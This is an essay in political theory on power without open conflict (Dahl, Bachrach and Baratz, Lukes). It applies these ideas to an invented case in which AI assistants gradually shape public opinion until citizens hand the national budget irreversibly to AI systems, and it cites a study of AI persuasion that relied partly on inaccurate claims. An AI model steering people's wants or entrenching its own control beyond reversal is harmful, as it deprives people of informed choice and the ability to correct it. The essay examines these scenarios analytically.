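# Power Over What People Want, and Whether a Contented Consensus Shaped by AI Is Subjugation

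## Power over people who do not object

In political theory, power over others is the capacity to secure their compliance. The obvious cases involve resistance, as when a government jails its critics or an employer threatens to sack a striker. Since the 1960s, political theorists have argued about cases without resistance. People may go along with an arrangement, and even like it, because somebody has shaped their beliefs and wants so that they never object. Some theorists consider this the most effective form of power. Others reply that scholars who find power behind contentment are simply refusing to believe what contented people say about themselves.

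The dispute grew out of studies of American city politics and now extends to AI. Suppose that a population, after years of conversation with AI assistants, agrees to give AI systems lasting authority. One observer might see free consent, while another might see subjugation, the condition of people who live under another's power although they do not object. It is hard to say whether any evidence could settle their disagreement.

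### Power over and power to

"Power" can mean *power to*, the ability to get things done, or *power over*, a relation in which one party can get another to comply. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies this distinction to AI. Image generators give people with little artistic skill the power to make attractive pictures, but that alone gives nobody power over anyone else. An employer who uses software to monitor staff messages gains power over the staff.

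Lazar describes several ways one person can have power over another, using two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice can break Bob's arm. If she wants secrets from the firm where he works, she can threaten him with a broken arm, so that he can no longer keep quiet and stay unharmed, or she can hack into his computer and read his emails. She can also change what he believes and wants by showing him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society.

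Lazar thus counts even honest persuasion as an exercise of power over someone, so "power over" is a much broader idea than subjugation. A teacher who explains fractions has power over the class in this sense. Lazar holds that power over others always raises a moral objection, even when it serves good ends, but that objection can sometimes be answered. A critic who calls people subjugated therefore has to show more than that someone influenced them.

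### Three ways of getting compliance

Max Weber, a founder of sociology, defined power as the chance to realise one's own will "even against the resistance of others" (in the translation quoted on Who Rules America's web page *studying power*). The word "even" leaves room for power that meets no resistance, though later writers disagreed about how much. By 1963 they had many case studies of local politics but few general conclusions. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz attributed the lack of conclusions partly to confusion about what power is.

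**Winning an open conflict.** In 1957 Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do ...". A man who stands on a street corner and "commands" motorists to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep to the right without him. A police officer who makes traffic turn at a junction where it normally goes straight on does have power over the drivers. Dahl turned the idea into a measure, M, from *Macht*, the German word for power:

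M = P(B complies, given that A acts) − P(B complies, given that A does not act)

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, M is zero and the professor has no power over Jones in this matter. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who reliably responds to his father's requests to stay home and mow the lawn by going swimming.

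Dahl added that A's act must come before B's response. He pictured a company whose top officials carry out every policy the president announces. The president seems to be in charge, until an investigator learns that the head of the sales department proposed each policy to the president before he announced it.

**Agenda control.** In 1962 Bachrach and Baratz argued that the powerful can often avoid a contest like the one between Jones and his professor by keeping a grievance from ever coming up for decision. Suppose a head teacher sets the agenda for every parents' meeting and never includes the quality of the school dinners. The parents never lose a vote on the dinners because none is held, but they still have their complaint, and a researcher who talked to them would hear it. Bachrach and Baratz came to insist that where an investigator can find no conflict, open or hidden, one must presume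 that the consensus is real. They left the question of whether universal acquiescence was genuine to philosophers.

**Forming wants.** In *Power* (2005), whose central essay first appeared in 1974, Steven Lukes argued that power can also secure compliance by shaping people's beliefs and wants, so that no grievance forms. He called this the third dimension of power, and he held that "power is at its most effective when least observable". Suppose the firm that supplies the school dinners has also, for years, supplied the leaflets and cookery lessons that teach local families what a good dinner is. The parents like the food and nobody complains, so the head teacher has nothing to keep off the agenda. For Lukes, this counts as power if the dinners are against the parents' real interests, which are roughly what they would want if they could choose independently of the firm.

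Lukes calls the three ideas the one-dimensional, two-dimensional and three-dimensional views. The first label is unfair to Dahl if it describes his definition. David Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Lukes has since granted that Dahl's 1957 concept is broad enough to include agenda control and the shaping of wants, but maintains that a narrower idea drove Dahl's study of politics in New Haven, Connecticut. Baldwin also recalls that Dahl once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. In his blog essay *Lukes on power*, Daniel Little objects that the word "dimension" suggests quantities that vary independently, when winning, agenda-setting and want-shaping look more like tools in a toolkit. Little's comparison is better for most purposes, since the same firm or government can use all three in one week.

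### What "unfalsifiable" means

The school dinners show a problem with the third dimension of power. Parents who like the food because the supplier taught them to like it behave the same way at the school gate as parents who like it because it is good, so a critic determined to find power at work can find it in either school.

A claim is unfalsifiable when no possible observation would count against it. Suppose a man is convinced that his neighbour secretly dislikes him. If she passes him without a greeting, he feels confirmed. If she greets him warmly, he concludes that she is hiding her dislike, and if she brings him soup when he is ill, he puts it down to guilt. Nothing she could do would change his mind, so her behaviour gives him no evidence, although he thinks it gives him a great deal. He may still be right, because an unfalsifiable claim can be true. An untested claim can also be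 falsifiable. If he believes that she complained to the landlord about his dog, that belief is falsifiable even before he asks the landlord. He could make his larger suspicion falsifiable too, by deciding in advance what a friendly neighbour would do that a hostile one would not.

Critics accuse Lukes's approach of treating both protest and its absence as evidence of oppression, with the absence taken to show that the oppression is so thorough that its victims cannot see it. Nelson Polsby, a colleague of Dahl's, had made this complaint in 1963 against scholars who assign "real" interests to a social class and then discount what its members say. Lukes denies that it applies to him and maintains that his view yields hypotheses that can "in principle" be verified or falsified.

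### An invented case: the national budget

In a hypothetical country, nearly everyone has relied on AI assistants for five years. Over that time, support for permanently leaving the national budget to AI systems has risen from 50% to 90%. Nobody has threatened anyone, the state censors nothing, and nobody is protesting. AI systems now control the budget, and the means of reversing this have lapsed.

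In this budget case, if no supporter changed sides, four out of five people who did not support the arrangement at the start now do. The result is an uncontested consensus, meaning wide agreement with no visible protest or suppressed complaint. There are two competing explanations for it.

One explanation is that people relied on AI systems daily, saw them do well, and came to trust them, as a sensible person would come to trust a reliable accountant. If so, 90% support is no more sinister than 90% support for vaccination.

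On the other hand, the AI assistants that people consulted about public spending shaped what they wanted. Over thousands of small exchanges, the assistants favoured the view that such matters should be left to AI systems, and people came to want the arrangement they were going to get. Their satisfaction is real, but because the arrangement produced it, it is not evidence that the arrangement is acceptable.

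Both can also be true. The systems may have managed money well while the assistants chose which results people heard about.

An observer finds no defeated opponent and no smothered complaint, which leaves only the third dimension of power to consider. (Republican theorists, for whom the wrong of domination is being exposed to a power one cannot check, would focus on the lapsed means of reversal and care less about what anyone wants.) Dahl's measure does not settle the matter either, because it requires the chance that a citizen would have supported the arrangement without the assistants. The 50% of five years earlier is a poor estimate of that chance. In the Jones example Dahl assumed that nothing else relevant had changed, but a great deal changes in five years, and in a country where nearly everyone uses an assistant there is hardly anyone left to compare with. To apply his rule about timing,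 somebody would also have to find out whether the assistants' answers favoured the arrangement before users did, or merely echoed opinions that users already held.

If all this were known and M were large, we could conclude that the assistants had changed people's minds, but not whether they had done so through honest evidence or manipulation.

The budget case is plausible because AI systems can already shift opinion in conversation more than skilled people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, since revised) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking with an AI system or a human persuader. Elite competitive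 debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

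These effects came from single conversations with systems instructed to persuade, and they faded. When the researchers followed up with participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A lasting rise of 40 percentage points across a whole country would be far larger and would have to come from repetition. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow.

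Their findings on how the persuasion worked bear on the two explanations. When the AI systems were held to human message lengths and typing speeds, they lost their advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of checkable claims made in the conversation best predicted a persuader's success, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. Citizens in the budget case could therefore sincerely report that their assistants had given them many good reasons, whether or not the reasons were good.

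## The pluralist view: without conflict, power cannot be shown

Pluralists would not call the citizens in the budget case subjugated, but they would not have to call them free either. Pluralists are political scientists, such as Dahl and Polsby, who concluded from research on American cities that many groups shared power there and no single class ruled. In their view, a researcher can show that one party has power over another only by finding occasions when the two wanted different things and one got its way. The budget case contains no such occasion.

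### Who governed New Haven

Pluralism developed during a dispute over whether hidden elites held power. In the 1950s Floyd Hunter concluded that an elite ran Atlanta, and C. Wright Mills made a similar argument about national politics. Merelman (1968) writes in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* that such writers commonly asked who had a reputation for power, or assumed that people with the means to rule were ruling. Dahl complained, in a passage quoted in sociologist G. William Domhoff's *Who Rules America?*, that neither Hunter nor Mills had seriously tried to examine "an array of specific cases".

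Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, added that people can state the belief in hidden rulers in a way that makes it "virtually impossible to disprove". If a city's mayor and councillors do not look like a ruling elite, a believer can say that covert leaders stand behind them. If an investigator finds those leaders and they do not rule either, the believer can say that another group stands behind them, and so on. To stop this regress, Dahl proposed that the researcher name the members of the supposed elite, collect a fair sample of important decisions on which they and other groups wanted different things, and check whether the elite regularly got its way.

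He then studied New Haven and published the results in 1961 as *Who Governs?*. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real estate. Dahl did not take this as proof that they ran the city. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, calls confusing potential with actual power perhaps the most common error in the field.

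Dahl looked at decisions in three areas: party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education. From interviews and public records he worked out who had taken part, and he credited people with direct influence if they had successfully proposed a policy or vetoed someone else's. Then he compared the areas to see whether the same names kept turning up. (This was one of six measures of influence in the book, as Baldwin points out, and critics have largely ignored the other five.)

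Only a few people had much direct influence in any area, and they were mostly different people in each one. Ordinary citizens had indirect influence, because elected leaders considered how voters were likely to react. The rich and the socially prominent were no longer the same people. Dahl counted 231 "Social Notables" and 238 "Economic Notables", with only 24 names on both lists. Before 1840 a small group of old families had held the wealth, education, social standing and public offices. By the 1950s different groups held each of these, and someone short of money might still have votes. Dahl called this a system of "dispersed inequalities".

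He also considered five patterns that leadership in a city might follow, from secret rule by the Economic Notables to open fighting between rival groups. He found four of them in New Haven, in different periods or areas of policy, and rejected only secret rule by the Notables. None of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at a secret group, and several years of research had turned up no clue to one. Researchers who claimed to have found such groups in other cities had evidently seen through the secrecy, so a group that left no trace in New Haven was improbable. This reasoning works well against a conspiracy, whose members might talk, but less well against the shaping of wants, which may involve no secret for anyone to reveal.

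Domhoff disputes Dahl's account, in which the mayor of New Haven and his aides started urban renewal programmes and then persuaded business to support them. Domhoff argues that the city's leading businessmen, who had many links with the local Manufacturers' Association and the Chamber of Commerce, shaped the programme and pushed for it. Both claims are about who proposed what and when, so documents and witnesses can count for or against them. Pluralists want every claim about power to be testable in this way.

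### Why pluralists insist on behaviour

Polsby argued in 1963 that open conflict is the closest thing in politics to an experiment on who has power. It shows what people would have done if left alone, which is the part of Dahl's measure, M, that a researcher can otherwise only guess at. If shopkeepers fight a plan to close their street and the mayor closes it anyway, their objections show that they would have kept it open. When the shopkeepers and the mayor agree, the researcher has no such evidence.

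A reputation for power is a poor substitute for evidence from actual conflicts. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, recalls a study of Seattle in which Delbert Miller used reputations to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. The most important issue during Miller's research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have restricted agreements requiring workers to join a union. Most of the leading men on his list favoured it but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed.

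Polsby also put the burden of proof on whoever alleges power. He would presume that a banker spends his time on banking until the banker's activities show that he is steering the city's decisions. By the same rule, in the budget case we would presume that an assistant answering questions about public spending is only answering them, until someone produces evidence of steering.

Merelman turned these arguments on Bachrach and Baratz, whom he called "neo-elitists". He thought they were rescuing the theory of elite rule with claims no researcher could check, and he cited the philosopher Karl Popper on falsifiability. He also doubted that an elite could keep a whole community quiet for long, because leaders specialise and specialists quarrel, and because people active in politics tend to hold stronger ideological views than their followers and want to act on them. Even the close-knit leaders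 of "Springdale", a small town studied by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman, could not always agree. If an elite is at work, a patient researcher should therefore eventually see it split. This argument is less reassuring in the budget case, because millions of conversations with copies of a few AI models need not produce the rivalries that divide human leaders.

Wolfinger's complaint was more practical. Nobody had done field research explicitly on "nondecisions", Bachrach and Baratz's term for the choices by which the powerful keep grievances off the agenda, and he thought much of the necessary data could not be obtained. He also thought the term had come to cover nearly everything. In their Baltimore research, Bachrach and Baratz had counted a business association's warm support for racial integration as a nondecision, on the ground that it kept middle-class and militant Black residents divided,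 but opposing integration would almost certainly have counted as one too.

People subject to agenda control still have complaints that a researcher might hear. Dahl had already considered a harder case in 1958, when he granted that an elite might influence opinion strongly enough to create a "false consensus". He argued that if the consensus never breaks, nobody can work out who rules and who obeys. If it does break, then at some point while opinions are forming, one group will propose and block while the rest only respond, and researchers can find that point by studying particular decisions.

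Bachrach and Baratz accepted the first half of this argument. In a 1968 reply to Merelman, they conceded that if everyone in a community shared a set of beliefs, "no one could tell whether the consensus was 'false' or 'genuine'". The concession matters because they were the pluralists' leading critics. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they suspected that their idea of interests, which relied on people's own view of their interests, was too narrow for a full analysis of a consensus without dissent.

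The concession covers a belief that everyone holds, but in the budget case one citizen in ten does not support the arrangement. Although none of these people is protesting, a researcher could learn something by asking them what they read, whom they consulted and whether they use the assistants less than their neighbours do.

### Four charges in one

The accusation that "these contented people are subjugated" is unfalsifiable combines four complaints, and they are not equally strong.

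One complaint is that critics read silence as proof of power. Nobody is protesting about the budget, so the critic concludes that the assistants have done their work thoroughly. But people who had agreed freely would be silent too. Suppose an observer starts by giving a 30% chance to the claim that the assistants manufactured the consensus. She thinks the country would be quiet with probability 95% if they had, and 90% if people had agreed freely. By Bayes' rule, the quiet should raise her estimate only slightly:

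(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

With the same figures, a protest would lower her estimate to about 18%, because protest is twice as likely where people's views are their own. A critic who also counts a protest as confirmation has made a mistake in arithmetic, because an event and its absence cannot both raise the probability of the same claim.

Critics also decide what other people's interests are. One observer of the budget case says citizens have a real interest in controlling public money, and concludes that they are subjugated. Another says their real interest is in good hospitals and low debt, which the AI systems provide, and concludes that they are well served. The two can reach these opposite conclusions while agreeing on every fact about the country. Lukes maintains that claims about real interests are testable, but anyone testing them would first have to settle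 which observer has described the interest correctly.

The claim that the assistants produced the consensus also implies that support would have been lower without them, and nobody can observe the same country without assistants. Every causal claim about a single historical event has this difficulty. Historians argue about whether a war caused a famine without being able to observe the same years at peace. They use comparable places, earlier periods and the order of events, and field researchers studying power have used similar substitutes. The missing comparison makes the claim hard to test, but not unfalsifiable.

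Finally, critics may treat a person's denial that she is subjugated as evidence that she is. A retired nurse says that she has read the budget reports, thinks the AI systems do a better job than the ministers did, and does not feel subjugated. The critic replies that the assistants would have taught her to say exactly that. Had she admitted to doubts, the critic would have taken them at face value. Wolfinger found something close to this in Bachrach and Baratz, who wrote that directly questioning the people concerned would be "to little avail", partly because they might be unaware of what was happening to them.

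More evidence, or more careful reasoning about it, could in principle answer the complaints about silence and the missing comparison. But the complaint about interests is about who is entitled to say what another person wants, or ought to want. Further surveys would not settle that, because observers disagree about how much weight survey answers deserve.

The complaint about denial is also mainly about authority, though it is partly about evidence. The nurse is the best witness to what she wants, but a much poorer one to how she came to want it. If the assistants had slanted the reasons they gave her, those reasons might have seemed just as good to her, so her report that they were good is weak evidence that they were. A critic can doubt her account of the causes and still accept that she is satisfied, but is wrong to dismiss whatever she says and then present the dismissal as a finding.

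### Taking people's wants as they are

Liberals have a further reason to accept people's stated wants, and it would hold even if psychologists could trace where every want came from. Suppose the person who calls the 90% subjugated leads a party supported by the other 10%. If the majority's wants are not really their own, the party may feel entitled to overrule them for their own good, and it will take their objections as further proof that they need its help. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that someone who claims to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore their actual wishes and oppress them in the name of those selves.

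The liberal safeguard is to treat an adult's wants as her own and leave it to her to change them, even though she may choose badly or have been influenced by others. Liberals justify this by comparing two mistakes. If a government accepts manufactured wants, people may live under an arrangement they would otherwise have rejected. If it wrongly declares people's wants manufactured, it takes away their say and leaves them no way to answer back. Liberals generally fear the second mistake more, because it gives power to whoever makes the diagnosis, and ambitious people will want to make it.

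This is a strong argument about how to respond to a verdict of subjugation, but it does not show that the verdict is false. A critic might believe the citizens are subjugated and still refuse to overrule them, asking only that the firms publish how they train the assistants or that the country vote again.

The safeguard also depends on people being able to change their minds and have the change take effect. In the budget case, citizens no longer have a way to reverse the arrangement. If support fell back to 50%, the AI systems would still control the money. Deferring to what the citizens want now therefore protects them less than deferring to voters who can choose differently next time. It also protects whoever formed their wants, since a government that had trained the assistants to praise its own policy could answer every critic by pointing to the polls.

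### Agreement that somebody manufactured

In a variant of the budget case, a court forces the firms behind the assistants to open their records, which show that managers tuned the assistants to favour AI control of the budget. In a very similar neighbouring country, the same firms made no such change, and support stayed at 50%.

Most people would conclude that the firms had exercised power over the public. A researcher who looks only for winners and losers would reach the same result as before, since nobody lost a vote or had a complaint. If the researcher then says that no power was involved, that claim is unfalsifiable, because no discovery about how people came to agree could refute it. The pluralists made the same charge against their opponents.

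In a passage quoted in *Lukes on power*, Lukes rightly faults pluralists, along with Bachrach and Baratz, for concluding that power requires conflict from the premise that it "only shows up" in conflict. A doctor who diagnoses an infection only when the patient has a fever may be right not to diagnose one in a patient without a fever, but she would be wrong to declare that patient healthy.

Pluralists do not have to take that step. Dahl's 1957 definition does not mention conflict, and it covers a student who cheerfully reads a book because his professor suggested it. In a rejoinder to the political scientist Frederick Frey, Wolfinger agreed that analysts who attend only to overt conflict "miss many exercises of power". Baldwin argues that the whole debate was about ways of measuring power and had little to do with Dahl's concept of it. On that reading, pluralists would conclude that nobody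 has shown subjugation in the original budget case. That conclusion leaves the question open and is much easier to defend than the claim that the citizens are free.

Dahl had also seen agreement managed in New Haven. The mayor, Richard Lee, set up a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents, which regularly endorsed his redevelopment plans. In a passage quoted in City Ethics' *Winter Reading*, Dahl wrote that the commission made the programme look nonpartisan and "inhibited criticisms" of even its most daring parts. According to a study that Wolfinger cites, by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation for being under the mayor's control.

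In *Who Governs?* Dahl went further and wrote that leaders "also shape preferences". He thought direct evidence probably could not yet settle how much they did this and how much they merely responded to what voters wanted. He expected leaders' capacity to shape wants to be relatively high where they agree with one another and combine their resources, because citizens then depend on them for information and hear little about alternatives. He expected it to be lower where leaders compete for support, since citizens have other sources and rivals can counter one another's persuasion. New Haven in the 1950s was closer to the competitive case.

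Dahl's condition lets a pluralist investigate the budget case even though nobody is protesting. The researcher can find out how many independent firms supply the assistants, whether the assistants' answers about public spending differ, and whether citizens regularly hear the case against the arrangement from anyone else. If a few systems give everyone much the same answers, there is a large opportunity to shape what people want, though that would not prove that anybody used it.

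The court records would supply the missing evidence. They show the point where one group proposes and the rest respond, which researchers need to look for because of Dahl's dilemma. A pluralist could add the tuning of the assistants to the list of key decisions and ask who proposed it, who could have vetoed it and whether the public had any part in it. This works only if there was such a decision and the researcher looks beyond those that everyone already recognises as political.

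## Lukes's radical view: power that forms people's wants

Dahl held that if a consensus never breaks, nobody can work out who rules. Lukes thinks a researcher can look for power even in an unbroken consensus, because open conflict is only one kind of evidence of power. His theory addresses why people willingly go along with arrangements that harm them. He took this question partly from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who asked, while in a Fascist prison, why workers in Western democracies consented to capitalism.

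### Harm without a quarrel

In his 1974 essay, Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to ...". People constantly affect one another, so a definition of power has to pick out the effects that matter, and Lukes chose those that harm people's interests. A woman who paints her front door red affects everyone who walks past, but she exercises no power over them in this sense, because the door doesn't harm their interests.

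He presented the three views of power as readings of this definition that disagree about what people's interests are. Pluralists look at the policies people openly support or oppose. Bachrach and Baratz add the grievances that never reach the agenda. Lukes adds real interests, which people may not recognise as their own.

He therefore rejected Bachrach and Baratz's rule that a researcher who finds no grievance must presume that the consensus is real. The rule excludes a manipulated consensus by definition. He also asked what counts as a grievance. It might be a worked-out demand, a complaint aimed at nobody in particular, or only a vague unease, and a researcher looking only for demands would miss the unease.

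Lukes named three reasons why people who feel no grievance may accept their place. They may see no alternative to the existing order, think it natural and unchangeable, or value it as divinely ordained and beneficial. In the budget case, one citizen cannot imagine anyone but the AI systems running the country's finances. Her brother can, but he believes that modern economies have become too complex for ministers to manage and that the change was bound to come. Their neighbour has considered the alternatives and thinks the arrangement is a good one. All three would tell a pollster that they support it, but only the neighbour would be expressing approval in the ordinary sense, since the brother and sister are closer to resignation.

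Lukes expects to find latent conflict beneath such acceptance, a clash between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of the people they exclude. The conflict is latent because the two sides would want incompatible things if the excluded came to see their real interests, which may never happen. We can call a glass fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because we have seen similar glasses break. Likewise, anyone who claims that a latent conflict exists needs evidence from comparable cases.

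### Where power stops

Lukes adapted a set of terms from Bachrach and Baratz to show which ways of securing compliance are power in the 1974 sense.

| Term | How A gets B to comply | Is it power? |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A threatens to deprive B of something | Yes |
| Force | A leaves B no choice | Yes |
| Manipulation | B does not recognise the source of the demand or exactly what it is | Yes |
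| Influence | A changes B's course without any threat | Only if their interests conflict |
| Authority | B finds the command, or the way A arrived at it, reasonable by B's own values | Only if their interests conflict |

Suppose the players in an orchestra follow their conductor because they want a good performance and trust her judgement. She has authority over them, but their interests do not conflict with hers, so on this map she has no power over them. Now suppose she has taught them to regard unpaid rehearsals as an honour, and that these are against their real interests. The players are as content as before, but her authority has become a form of power.

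Other theorists used the word "power" for willing cooperation. The sociologist Talcott Parsons tied it to the pursuit of collective goals, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt to people's ability to act together. Lukes objected that these definitions leave out conflict, since a ruler who exploits people no longer counts as having power over them. He could make all of Parsons's and Arendt's points about cooperation by calling it influence instead.

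Lukes saw no way to decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power. If an accountant gives a client good reasons to sell his house, she has caused him to do something he would not otherwise have done, which looks like power. But the client has accepted the reasons for himself, so the sale seems to result from the reasons rather than from her. In practice the question is less pressing, because Lukes's map of power excludes persuasion between people whose interests do not conflict. Lazar, by contrast, counts honest persuasion as power over someone even when it benefits them.

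The budget case therefore depends on whether interests conflict. If the AI systems' decisions serve the citizens well and seem reasonable to them, nobody has power over the citizens in the 1974 sense, although the systems control all public money. If the decisions work against the citizens' real interests, the same contentment is a sign of successful power. An observer could not tell from the contentment alone which was the case.

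### What the accuser must supply

Lukes called his view of power "ineradicably evaluative" but insisted that people can test claims made with it. He held that identifying people's real interests involves a value judgement and still rests on "empirically supportable and refutable hypotheses". Similarly, engineers who call a bridge unsafe rely on a judgement about how much risk to drivers is acceptable, but once they have set that standard, measurements can show whether the bridge meets it.

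Lukes asked two things of anyone who claims that A has power over B. They must justify a counterfactual, a claim about what B would have thought or done if A's power had not been at work, and they must specify how A prevented B from thinking or doing it. He pointed out that every claim about power, including Dahl's, implies a counterfactual. Where there is open conflict, as between the shopkeepers and the mayor, the losers' demands already supply the counterfactual. Lukes thought this was one reason so many researchers had mistaken conflict for a necessary part of power.

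Lukes left B to identify B's own real interests, under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation. He also suggested that when A makes B do something that B dislikes but that is in B's real interests, this power ends once B recognises those interests. A ruler could abuse this reasoning by claiming that his subjects would thank him later, and Lukes feared "a paternalist licence for tyranny". Leaving the judgement to B guards against this, because the ruler's opinion of what his subjects really want does not decide their real interests. This partly answers Berlin's warning about people who claim to speak for the "real" selves of others.

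Where there is no conflict, evidence of what people would otherwise want has to be indirect. Lukes suggested watching what happens when control loosens. Gramsci had observed that the Catholic Church suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution violently interrupted its contact with the faithful. Lukes added the example of how Czechs reacted in 1968, when the state relaxed its control. He also thought that the political scientist Matthew Crenson had met both requirements in a study of why some American cities ignored their polluted air.

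Researchers can also look at what people in low positions do in ordinary times when they see a way out. Lukes discussed the Indian caste system, which can look to an outsider like a genuine consensus in favour of hierarchy. He cited the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas, who found that low castes often gave up meat and alcohol and adopted Brahmin rites, although the system forbade this in theory, and could rise within a generation or two. Lukes raised the objection that trying to rise within a hierarchy seems to imply accepting it. He thought it more telling that Untouchables, at the bottom of the system, had converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. The most recent mass conversion he mentioned was led by B. R. Ambedkar in 1956.

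Lukes granted that such evidence is never conclusive. The conversions are good evidence of what the converts wanted, but weaker evidence about people who had the same opportunity and stayed. Some may have feared the consequences of leaving, and others may have believed in the system.

A further complication arises when more than one cause would have been enough. Suppose a citizen uses assistants from two firms, and either one alone would have persuaded her to support the budget arrangement. Dahl's measure, M, is zero for each firm, because she would still support the arrangement without that firm's assistant. Lukes would say that both firms exercised "operative" power, because each did enough to produce the result. He reserved "effective" for power that makes a difference, which neither firm's did by itself. Counting operative power is a sensible way to stop each firm from excusing itself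 by citing the other's influence. But it also loosens the test, since a critic can now allege power over a citizen who would have agreed anyway, for instance because the AI systems managed the money well. The critic should at least state which other causes she is assuming were absent.

### The counterfactual as a compressed argument

Nobody observes what would have happened, so one objection to Lukes is that a counterfactual is a compressed argument, and that citing it as a finding hides its premises. "If I had watered the plant, it would have lived" depends on the plant having been otherwise healthy, the summer having been dry, and plants of this kind surviving dry summers when watered. Gardeners can check each of these. "Without the assistants, she would have opposed the arrangement" also depends on several premises, including a general theory about what people want when nobody shapes their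 wants, and that theory is what the two sides disagree about.

Lukes reports that Wolfinger had made a similar point. Suppose a theory predicts that people at the bottom of an unequal society will protest if left to themselves, but they do not protest. Either someone used power to keep them quiet or the theory was wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

Lukes answered that a researcher who cannot show that someone used power is not entitled to conclude that nobody did. He is right, but his answer does not settle which of Wolfinger's two possibilities is true. Only evidence independent of the silence can favour one of them, such as a comparable group that was free to choose, or documents showing how someone prevented the protest. The objection also applies to Dahl, because his measure, M, depends on a counterfactual too. When two sides have fought openly, people usually accept the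 premises behind the counterfactual without asking for them to be stated.

Ted Benton, an early critic, doubted that B could ever be the one to decide what her real interests are, because an outside observer has to decide which conditions make her autonomous enough for her choices to count. If A's power over B is withdrawn for a while, the observer must judge whether enough of it has gone and whether a third party, C, has taken A's place. In the budget case, citizens who gave up their assistants for a year might instead be influenced by newspapers owned by the former finance minister. Benton also questioned whether someone who had grown up under entirely different influences would still be B, and so whether her choices could reveal anything about B's interests.

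In 2005 Lukes conceded that claims about hidden interests need a standpoint outside the people concerned, and that no definitive list of real interests will ever settle the argument. What counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain and on a framework the researcher must defend. Someone giving a material explanation of why workers accept capitalism, for example, would look at their material interests. Each claim can be tested once its author has said which interests are meant, but two critics with different frameworks can reach opposite verdicts on the same people without either being refuted.

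### Inaction, ignorance and groups

The 1974 essay ends by discussing why it is hard to identify how power works. Lukes thought that people can exercise power by doing nothing, without realising it, or as members of a group, and each of these makes the evidence harder to find.

When power works through inaction, a researcher may face what Lukes called a double non-event: a company does nothing, so no public debate takes place. He argued that a failure to act can have definite consequences if we know what acting would have led to. If a lifeguard stays in his chair while someone drowns, we can still say what his inaction caused. The firms behind the assistants might similarly have noticed a lean towards AI control and left it alone.

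People can also be unaware of their own deeper motives, of how others see their actions, or of the consequences of what they do. Lukes thought ignorance of consequences was the difficult case. He argued that a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over the public even if its managers do not know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Ignorance therefore excuses the powerful only when nobody in their position could have known better. Lukes acknowledged that deciding what they could have known takes historical judgement.

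An AI firm could use either defence. If a week of testing would have revealed that its assistant favoured AI control of public money, the firm is like the drug company. It is more like the early cigarette makers if each answer looked balanced and the effect appeared only over thousands of conversations, where no available test could detect it.

When a group seems to hold power, it can be hard to separate its power from the effects of social structure. Some Marxists, including Nicos Poulantzas, explained events through the structure of society and treated individuals as its bearers. Lukes replied that a society in which structure determined everything would have no place for power. In his view, saying that a group exercised power implies that its members could have combined to act differently. He tied power to the ability to act differently because the point of locating power is to hold someone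 responsible for the consequences. For the same reason he does not count machines as holders of power, so in the budget case he would look for the people behind the assistants. If many firms had each trained an assistant on the opinions of the day, and no group of people could have changed the outcome, Lukes would have to say that social forces formed their wants and nobody exercised power over the citizens.

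### From harm to compliance

In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes called his 1974 definition of power "entirely unsatisfactory". It described only the exercise of power, whereas power is a capacity. A judge who can pass a death sentence has that power even when the court is closed. The definition also equated power over people with harm to them, although teachers, therapists and coaches may use their power over others to benefit them. And it assumed that each person has a unified set of interests, when a person's interests are usually many and often conflict.

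Lukes redefined power as the ability to bring about significant effects by furthering one's own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse. Power *over* others is the ability to constrain their choices and so secure their compliance. Domination, a narrower idea, is power that works against people's interests and stops them from living as their "own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he took from Spinoza. He now said that his 1974 essay had been about domination and had mistakenly presented it as the whole of power.

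He has kept to the broader definition. In a preface written four years after the third edition of 2021 and published by Circus Bazaar, he describes social and political power as the capacity to secure compliance, "whether or not this works to their advantage or to their disadvantage or neither".

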